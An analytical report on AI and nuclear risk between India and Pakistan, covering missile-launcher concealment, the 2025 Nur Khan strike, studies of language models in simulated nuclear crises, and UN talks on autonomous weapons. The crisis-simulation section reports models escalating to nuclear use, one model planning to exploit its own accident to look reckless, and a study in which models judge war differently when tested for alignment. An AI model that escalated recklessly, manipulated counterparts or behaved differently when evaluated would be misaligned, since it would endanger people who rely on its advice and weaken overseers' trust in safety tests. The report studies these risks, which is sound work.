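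Early dispersal is most dangerous while the launchers are leaving their garages. Once they are hidden, Pakistan has less reason to fire first because it can expect some of them to survive. Before then, Indian software could detect the empty garages within minutes, but it could not show whether Pakistan was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. If Indian leaders assumed the worst, they would have a reason to attack before the launchers disappeared, while the convoys carrying warheads were also exposed. India could reduce this risk by treating the departure of launchers as a normal precaution, but it would have to decide on that policy before a crisis.

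### AI for the side that hides

AI can also help Pakistan hide its launchers. Most satellites follow predictable orbits, so software can work out when none is overhead and plan a launcher's movements for those gaps. If images come three hours apart, a launcher could drive for one hour and spend the other two under a bridge or in a shed. Pakistan could also run its own image-recognition software on pictures of its garrisons to learn what reveals a launcher, then improve the camouflage or decoys.

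Indian Defense News reported that General N. S. Raja Subramani, India's chief of defence staff, said in 2026 that Pakistan's space capability was improving with Chinese help and that India should assume Pakistan would have access to Chinese surveillance. That access would give Pakistan more images for training AI to find mobile missiles.

India would also have to find nearly every launcher, while Pakistan needs only a few to survive. With 30 launchers, if modestly better camouflage cut the chance of finding each one from 0.9 to 0.8, the average number of survivors would double from three to six, and the chance of finding all 30 would fall from 4 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

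This is a good reply to the claim that AI will make Pakistan's launchers vulnerable. It works less well against Khan's argument about fear, because Pakistan can test its camouflage only against its own software. If India keeps its best program secret, Pakistani officers cannot know whether it can distinguish their decoys from real launchers. They may keep preparing for the worst even if their launchers are well hidden.

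### The strike on Nur Khan

India's attack on Nur Khan air base on 10 May 2025 shows how a conventional strike can resemble the start of an attack on nuclear forces. India has acknowledged the strike, and Press Information Bureau's *Forging One Force* (2025) lists the base among the air force's targets and names no nuclear site. Nur Khan was a plausible conventional target because it housed the tanker aircraft that refuelled Pakistani fighters in flight, but it is also close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. According to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025), an American official familiar with Pakistan's nuclear programme said that Pakistan's deepest fear was the destruction of its nuclear command authority.

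The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian think tank, says that India hit "command and control" facilities at the base and made further Pakistani air operations untenable. The second claim is a partisan boast. The first, if true, makes the strike more ambiguous, because an officer who heard that a command centre in Rawalpindi had been hit might not know at once whether it belonged to the air force or the nuclear forces.

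Other Indian actions that week also overlapped with the steps of a disarming attack.

| Step in a disarming attack | What India did by 10 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Blind the defender's radars | Attacked radars from 8 May and reportedly hit an early-warning aircraft |
| Disable nuclear command | Hit an air base near the headquarters, but not the headquarters |
| Destroy nuclear-capable aircraft | Damaged bases with possible nuclear roles, including Masroor and Sargodha |
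| Destroy launchers in their garrisons | No confirmed strike |
| Hunt launchers on the road | No published evidence |

The base at Sargodha caused further confusion because it is near the Kirana Hills, a site long linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme, where local videos appeared to show at least one explosion. An Indian air marshal denied that India had aimed at the hills, and Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion might have been unintentional.

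The pattern fits a campaign against Pakistan's air force much better than one against its nuclear weapons. An attacker trying to disarm Pakistan would have hit the missile garrisons in the first minutes, before the launchers could leave. But Pakistani leaders had to judge the attack while it was happening, without knowing what India would strike next. The adviser who spoke of 30 to 45 seconds of warning was describing the missile that hit this base, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*.

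Senior American officials became particularly concerned after the strike, according to press reports that Kimball and Liang cite. Pakistan responded with more restraint, retaliating with conventional weapons and accepting a ceasefire the same day. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, argues that the crisis did not show that deterrence had collapsed, but that India is now testing how much punishment Pakistan will absorb. If so, India may strike such bases again. If Pakistani leaders believed by then that India's new satellites could follow their launchers, they would have more reason to treat another strike on Nur Khan as the start of a larger attack.

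### Shared missiles and shared networks

Nur Khan was ambiguous because conventional and nuclear facilities stood close together. Pakistan's missiles are also ambiguous, since all of its nuclear launchers can probably fire conventional warheads too. *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026) reports that Pakistan held back its Babur cruise missiles in May 2025 because the Strategic Plans Division holds all of them and India might have seen preparations to fire one as a sign of imminent nuclear use.

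Pakistan's new rocket force is meant to reduce this confusion, but separating conventional missiles from nuclear ones could make the nuclear launchers easier to find. If both kinds use similar lorries and roads, each conventional launcher acts as a decoy for a nuclear one, and an Indian crew hunting conventional missiles may destroy a nuclear launcher by mistake. If Pakistan makes them look different, Indian software can use those differences to track the nuclear launchers. Pakistan could partly avoid this dilemma by keeping the two forces in different regions and telling India which areas hold only conventional missiles, though that would expose the conventional force.

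Conventional and nuclear forces can also be entangled through shared communications. India's Defence Communication Network carries voice, data and video for the army, navy and air force, and for the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons. If Pakistani hackers broke into it to disrupt air defences, Indian officers might think the hackers were trying to cut the nuclear forces off from their leaders. The hackers might not even know they had reached a nuclear link. Khan warns that leaders who distrust their communications or warning data may act quickly because they fear being unable to act later. Separate backup links for the nuclear forces would let leaders check before deciding, provided that the intruders had not reached those links as well.

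## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the software behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Armies have begun to test them as planning aids. US Army scientists designed an experimental tool, COA-GPT, to cut planning time for an operation from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that used language models to analyse possible courses of action in a war game.

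India, Pakistan and five other nuclear states have said that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. Language models are also unusually easy to study, because any researcher can run a commercial one through a simulated crisis thousands of times. By comparison, nobody outside the Indian state can test ECAS, the signals-analysis software the Indian army used in 2025.

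### Language models in the Indian and Pakistani armed forces

Judging by its announcements, India's army uses language models mostly for office work. Besides the small models it used in May 2025, it displayed a service called EKAM in February 2026. EKAM is cut off from the internet and offers AI chat, translation, summaries and document search, according to Daily Excelsior's *Indian Army showcases Indigenous AI arsenal at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The Defense Post's *Neuralix AI Fires Up India’s Military Tech Revolution With Homegrown Defense AI* reports that a start-up in Karnataka has built a model for "defense workflows" under a defence ministry programme.

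The army is also interested in AI for war games. In *The Case for Tech-Based Wargaming in the Indian Armed Forces*, Rawat (2024) urged the army to combine human and AI players. On 20 February 2026 the army's wargaming centre held a seminar on how simulations and AI-enabled analysis could improve operational planning, according to Halldale's *India Signals Step‑Change in Military Wargaming and Simulation* (2026). None of these announcements describes a language model recommending military action in a crisis. It is unclear from published accounts of the Pakistan Air Force's AI centre whether Pakistani planners use language models.

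### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five language models in a game where a single model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the most erratic model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and its developers train it towards the answers they prefer. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an invented US–China crisis. The models and experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed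 with the scenario.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not help. But the two main studies of 2026 found very different rates at which models turn to nuclear weapons, probably largely because the researchers built their tests differently.

### Models as national leaders

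In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The invented countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

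In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic protest and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

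One or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other, a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 per cent of the games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike (one against the enemy's cities). Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". A summary by King's College London, Payne's university, understates the paper's result by mentioning only threats of nuclear strikes, in 95 per cent of scenarios.

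All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. There were three, and Gemini chose one of them deliberately. The other two resulted from the game's random accidents, which could push any nuclear-level action one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accidents turned both into attacks on cities.

These accidents resemble the one in 2022, when India fired a missile by mistake. In the games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and it could tell its opponent or keep quiet. In one game, Gemini wrote that its own accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use that impression to hold on to territory. Pakistan also couldn't be sure in 2022 whether the launch was an accident, though there is no evidence that India meant to exploit that uncertainty.

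GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games that it played against other models, but won six of the eight games with a deadline. A safety test with only open-ended games would have made it look restrained. However, Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the stakes may explain part of the change.

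### How the rules rewarded escalation

Payne found that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The most peaceful action the models took was returning all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

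The scoring offers a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its opponent attacked would therefore lose ground automatically. Threats of strategic strikes also gained much more territory once either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The score counted territory and military losses but not civilian deaths. Models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have worked out that escalating gained territory.

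The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently. GPT-5.2, for example, often stayed restrained while losing. But unlike a player in the simulation, a real leader who fires a nuclear weapon at an army doesn't earn a better score for the next threat, so the figure of 20 games in 21 can't be applied to a real crisis.

The small number of games is another weakness. Most pairs met only once in any given scenario, and a rerun might have gone differently. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) had already reported that models changed their decisions when someone reworded the prompt or ran it again.

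### Scenarios that resemble India and Pakistan

None of Payne's seven scenarios begins with a militant attack or gives either side a policy of no first use, but two share other features with South Asia.

In the Standoff scenario, both sides have put nuclear weapons close to a disputed territory, and the game ends after 12 turns. According to its briefing, State Alpha is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence, which is roughly how Pakistan sees its own position. But Alpha has more than five times as many warheads as its rival, while Pakistan has slightly fewer than India. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An Indian planner could make the same error by treating Pakistan's restraint in one crisis as proof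 that it would hold back in the next.

The First Strike scenario resembles a crisis in which each side fears a disarming attack. Each leader receives intelligence that the enemy may launch within hours and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Two of the three all-out attacks occurred in this scenario. However, the prompt also included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that fired first was partly following its instructions. Pakistani leaders who feared for their launchers would have other choices, such as dispersing them or telephoning New Delhi.

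Neither scenario tests the few minutes of warning that India and Pakistan would have. Payne sets deadlines in turns, not minutes. Even with so little warning, a language model can answer a question in seconds, but the officers reading the answer would run out of time.

### Models as advisers to India and Pakistan

Jensen and colleagues told models they were advisers, a role closer to one an army might use, and asked them to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 scenarios of this kind and another 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers named real countries as the decision-makers, asked eight models every question five times, shuffled the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

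On average, 19.9 per cent of the eight models' recommendations to Pakistan were for a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 11.2 per cent of those to India. All eight recommended nuclear options more often to Pakistan than to India. The table gives these shares, followed by how consistently each model answered the escalation questions for all nine nuclear states.

| Model | Nuclear options, India | Nuclear options, Pakistan | Questions with five identical answers | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
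|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 16.3% | 34.6% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 24.8% | 25% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.2% | 22.2% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 22.0% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% | 17.4% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9% | 16.2% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.6% | 13.6% | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.0% | 8.9% | 49% | 17% |
| All models | 11.2% | 19.9% | 43% | 24% |

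Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Random choice would have produced a nuclear recommendation 40 per cent of the time, because two of the five options were nuclear.

The difference between the two countries may reflect their doctrines, since only India promises not to use nuclear weapons first. A sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely included references to the acting state's own policies, such as China's promise of no first use. The researchers therefore decline to call the difference a bias. But a model trained on Pakistan's public statements about its doctrine may turn a threat meant to deter India into a recommendation for Pakistan. Such a model could also mislead Indian staff who used it to play Pakistan in a war game. GLM would choose nuclear options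 almost four times as often as ERNIE in that role, so the choice of model could change what the staff expected of Pakistan.

In one published scenario, which is close to Pakistan's worst fear, an enemy's conventional strikes destroy half of a country's nuclear arsenal during a war, and the model must recommend a response. In the printed example, China attacks the United States. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons, on the grounds that this would draw a clear line without starting a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues average their country results over all the scenarios, so these results do not show what the models would recommend to Pakistan in that situation.

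Each model's answers varied between runs, as well as differing from those of other models. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that the next run might contradict it. Officers could also repeat a question until they got the answer they wanted.

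The models advised both countries to refuse cooperation in about three quarters of their answers on arms control. The question format exaggerates this share, because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions about various countries, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

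### Why the two studies differ so much

The two results, 20 games in 21 and under 2 per cent of answers, differ partly because the studies counted different things. Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 choices each, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Their eight models recommended nuclear use in about 0.7 per cent of answers. A model with that chance of using nuclear weapons at each of 31 independent choices would use them at least once in about a fifth of games.

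A fifth is still far below 95 per cent. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the scoring, and some from the fact that Payne's models faced an opponent that escalated in return, while those in the benchmark answered only one question.

The wording of the prompts also affected some models' recommendations. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some questions, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's share of nuclear recommendations rose from 15.8 to 24.0 per cent, and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about four percentage points each. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. An army that tested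 a model in English would need to test it again before using it in Hindi or Urdu.

### What reduced escalation

Users can also push a model towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with eight countries, 14 days and 27 possible actions. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate easily because its developers had given it little safety training. Actions scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran the game ten times for each setting.

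The researchers first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word. They then tried adding short texts to the prompt: a summary of research on escalation, an instruction to think about balancing objectives against unwanted reactions, and an instruction to think about ways to de-escalate.

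| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research | not given | −8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but the lowest temperature and the de-escalation instruction each cut the final day's score by about 40 per cent. The instruction also reduced nuclear actions to zero, though they were already rare, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games.

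Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careful settings can help, but they tested only one small model in one game, which is weak evidence for so general a claim. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes the opposite view, arguing that nobody has a method for verifying that a model will not recommend catastrophic escalation. A 57 per cent lower score does not resolve that concern, because a model with a lower score could still recommend such escalation in rare cases.

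Neither a lower temperature nor an added sentence in the prompt makes the advice better by itself. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but Gemini, the most consistent model in the benchmark, also recommended nuclear use most often. The game did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always recommended doing nothing would have scored well. The wording of a prompt can also increase escalation. A general who asked only for ways to restore deterrence might get more recommendations to make threats than one who asked how to end the crisis.

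### From a simulation to a real crisis

Neither kind of experiment includes an officer who reads the model's advice and decides what to do with it. Payne's models acted as leaders with nobody to overrule them, while the benchmark's models gave advice that nobody received. An officer might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear war as absurd, or accept it under pressure because of automation bias. Jensen and colleagues call for experiments with people and models together, and for tests of the systems that armies install, since added documents and instructions can change a model's behaviour.

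Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference in its title. Alignment is the effort to make AI act as its developers intend. If the effect is general, good results in a safety test would be weaker evidence that a model would give good advice in a war.

People often escalate too, which makes a high rate of escalation by language models less meaningful. The simulation closest to a real crisis between India and Pakistan used human players. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes two games that BASIC, a British think tank, held in Bahrain in February 2026 with Indian and Pakistani participants. The countries were called Yellow and Purple so that players would think about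 the crisis instead of repeating national positions. Yellow began by attacking Purple over an alleged terrorist attack on one of its main cities, a starting point that some players disputed. Both teams tried to get outside powers to step in on their side, but the organisers did not allow it.

Each team saw its own moves as limited and defensive and the other's as aggressive, so both games escalated without either team intending it. In the first game, the players mainly feared the enemy. As the second game approached the nuclear threshold, they began to fear losing control of the crisis, which helped bring about a ceasefire in the final round.

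Payne's models did not make that turn, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that held leaders back in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The comparison with human players is suggestive but weak, because only the models played under a scoring rule that took territory from whoever held back. A fair test would give humans and models the same crisis. For South Asia, it would start with a militant attack, commit one side to no first use of nuclear weapons, allow only minutes to judge an incoming missile, and let only some of the human teams consult a model.

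## United Nations decisions on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

No international rule requires an army to test a language model in a simulated crisis before its planners use it. Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, and the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command only in December 2025. India and Pakistan both abstained on that resolution. They have long disagreed about autonomous weapons, mainly over whether new rules should be legally binding.

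### The CCW talks and the consensus rule

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 convention is a framework for separate protocols, each limiting one kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons there in 2014 and later gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, made up largely of diplomats.

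The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists India among the states that used this rule to block talks on a treaty. Russia gives the fullest defence of the rule in UN records. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), its delegate argued that November that all the key states developing these weapons take part in the Geneva group, and that the group balances humanitarian concerns against defence needs. This argument has some merit, because a treaty that Russia, the United States and India refused to join would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. But requiring consensus also lets these states weaken any agreement.

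Supporters of a treaty can get around the rule by using Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General must then ask the other parties for their views. If a majority of at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference follows and every state may attend, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), so a majority probably exists. It could start negotiations without Russian or American consent, but it could not make either country join the resulting protocol.

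### Two more years of talks

In September 2026 the experts agreed on a text after years of work under a Dutch chair. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as setting out "elements for an instrument", the parts from which states could build an agreement. That agreement could be a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration. Drafts from the previous two years covered weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. They would ban some of these weapons and set conditions on the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the September text.

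The elements then went to the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start negotiating rules. Russian objections over procedure forced delegates to cancel several formal meetings during the week, The News International reported, and they reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

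Nations at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which commits them to less than "negotiate" would. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

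The new task goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. However, any party can still block the text in 2028, or accept it but refuse to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it, so one adopted in late 2028 could not bind any state before mid-2029. India and Pakistan would each have to join it separately.

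### How India and Pakistan voted

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on disarmament are not binding. The First Committee votes on each draft in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | Main step | For–against–abstaining | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
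| 78/241, December 2023 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report | 152–4–11 | Against | For |
| 79/62, December 2024 | Set up consultations in New York | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| 80/57, December 2025 | Urged CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 | For | Almost certainly for |
| First Committee draft, October 2026 | Called on states to negotiate an instrument | 163 for; other totals unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

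The entries for 2023 and 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's roll calls for those years, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For 2025, India's diplomats confirmed that they had voted for the draft in the First Committee. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every state that opposed the resolution or abstained in the full Assembly, and includes neither India nor Pakistan. Each therefore voted in favour or did not vote, and Pakistan's earlier record makes a vote in favour much more likely. The 2026 figure comes from an ICRC statement that Anews quoted, which did not give individual countries' votes.

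India was one of four states that voted no in 2023, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia. The reasons it gave a year later probably explain that vote too. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024), India's Permanent Mission to the UN said that the CCW group was already dealing with the full range of concerns and that parallel talks would duplicate effort. India abstained on two paragraphs for this reason. It voted against a third because it thought the paragraph would widen the subject to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement", and it wanted states to settle first what counts as an autonomous weapon. It also opposed a paragraph on human rights law and international criminal law, saying that neither was a matter for the committee.

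By November 2025, India had dropped most of these objections. In the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025), India thanked the sponsors for their efforts to accommodate its concerns. It abstained on only one paragraph, again because of human rights law. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, records in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) that nine countries abstained on that paragraph in committee and none opposed it.

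The resolution changed more between 2024 and 2025 than India's position did. The 2024 text created a new forum in New York, while the 2025 text sent the main work back to the CCW and only encouraged states to hold further exchanges elsewhere. India repeated almost word for word its view that the CCW was the appropriate forum. It also stressed that the Geneva group was drafting its elements "without prejudging" what kind of instrument would result. India therefore accepted a text that looked ahead to negotiations, but did not endorse a treaty.

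The United States moved in the opposite direction, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but joining Russia, Israel and three others in voting against the one of 2025. This may have made it easier for India to vote in favour, since it no longer needed to be the state that opposed the resolution. If India privately wants to avoid a binding treaty, it can expect the United States and Russia to prevent a consensus on one.

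### A binding treaty or norms agreed by consensus

In 2013, Pakistan was among the first states to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 it proposed a legally binding instrument to the CCW group. It argues that such weapons will start an arms race and will make governments more willing to use force, because an attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers. It also considers existing law insufficient. International humanitarian law barely addresses whether a new weapon makes war between two nuclear powers more likely.

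In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that, in the conflict that May, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. The reported Harpy attacks on Pakistani radars lend his claim some support. But the Harpy is decades old, so his example is better evidence of a long-standing gap in the law than of a danger that AI has created.

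Pakistan's position also suits its interests. India has more money and a larger AI programme, so binding limits would probably restrict India more. Pakistan has been less keen on negotiations that could limit its own weapons. At the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, it has for years blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for bombs.

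India wants rules that strike "a balance between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and it wants them negotiated in the CCW. Because the CCW works by consensus, India could veto any provision it thought would weaken it against China or Pakistan. In its published explanations of vote, India has not permanently ruled out a binding protocol. Russia took a harder position in 2023, when it told the First Committee that it opposed any such instrument and that existing law needed no adaptation.

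Landmines offer some evidence for India's approach. India has not joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which other states concluded after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. It did join the CCW's weaker protocol on mines, and says it has stopped producing undetectable mines and made its existing ones detectable. The protocol thus appears to have changed Indian practice, which the ban did not. Pakistan has also joined the protocol but not the ban. If nearly 100 states wrote a strict treaty on autonomous weapons through Article 8, India might well stay out of it too, and Pakistan would then have little reason to limit itself.

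The case against India's approach is that it is slow. The parties agreed on a protocol on mines, but twelve years of discussing autonomous weapons have produced only 11 non-binding principles and a set of elements. Meanwhile, armies have bought and used the weapons. Once India has built its planned long-range drones around a particular degree of autonomy, it will find a rule against that degree of autonomy harder to accept.

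A binding treaty might still allow some of the weapons that worry Pakistan. The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. A Harpy attacks only known types of radar, so it would probably be restricted rather than banned. India might have to limit how long and over what area a Harpy could circle, or keep it away from towns. That would reduce the danger to civilians in Lahore, but a Harpy used within all these limits could still destroy a Pakistani early-warning radar during a nuclear crisis.

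News reports suggest that neither India nor Pakistan took a leading part in the November 2026 conference. Neither was among the seven sponsors of negotiations, and The News International lists the United States, Russia and Israel, but not India, as opponents of binding commitments. Both must have accepted the compromise, because an objection from either would have stopped it. The outcome fits India's position closely, since it keeps the work in the CCW and leaves the instrument's legal form open. It delays what Pakistan wanted but does not reject it.

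### The resolution on AI in nuclear command

Mexico led the drafting of resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The resolution, printed in full in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), starts from the fear that AI could distort the information that reaches leaders and shorten the time they have to respond. It also mentions malfunctions, intrusion and automation bias. It then takes four steps:

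1. It demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to explain how they put this into practice.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, including in regional forums.
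4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The word "demands" is strong for a non-binding text. The request to explain national practice is also voluntary, with an exception for national security.

According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Pakistan said it abstained partly because the resolution did not cover nuclear risks from AI outside command and control. Its other reason was that the resolution did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and what they disclose about them. The first objection is persuasive in South Asia because Pakistan's main worry about AI is probably that conventional Indian surveillance will find its missile launchers, and nothing in the resolution would limit that. The second may reflect Pakistan's dependence on secrecy. A description of how orders reach Pakistani launch crews might reassure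 India, but it could also show Indian planners which links to cut.

RSIS does not report India's reasons, but one may be that the resolution goes further than India has been willing to promise. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The words quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) are fairly mild and cover only the final decision, though the article presents them as a sharp warning.

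The resolution covers much more of the nuclear command system and also notes two narrower commitments by other states. China and the United States affirmed in 2024 that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in wording close to India's. Britain and France promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which also covers the information leaders receive.

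The difference would matter most when warning time is short. For example, software in an Indian warning centre might label a conventional Pakistani missile as probably nuclear when the prime minister has only four minutes to respond. If the prime minister ordered retaliation because of that label, a human would have made the decision and India would have kept to its principle. The British and French wording would also require people to be involved in producing the warning, and they might notice the mistake.

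Supporters of the resolution also criticised it. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not address the specifics of human control of nuclear weapons or set out the next steps in enough detail, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Egypt regretted that the drafters had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear states, which still refused to support it. Britain, France and the United States complained that it ignored the potential benefits of AI, while Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

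AI in warning systems could benefit India and Pakistan, for example by helping them recognise a stray missile sooner. A rule that kept AI out of these systems would also prevent such benefits. The resolution asks only for human oversight of systems that use AI, so it does not exclude these uses.

Neither country appears to have published the kind of policy that the resolution requests. India's 2003 nuclear doctrine gives the decision to political leaders but does not mention software, and Tewari added a principle without explaining how India applies it. The subject was back on the Assembly's agenda when Tewari spoke, but published accounts don't show whether the First Committee voted on a new text in 2026.

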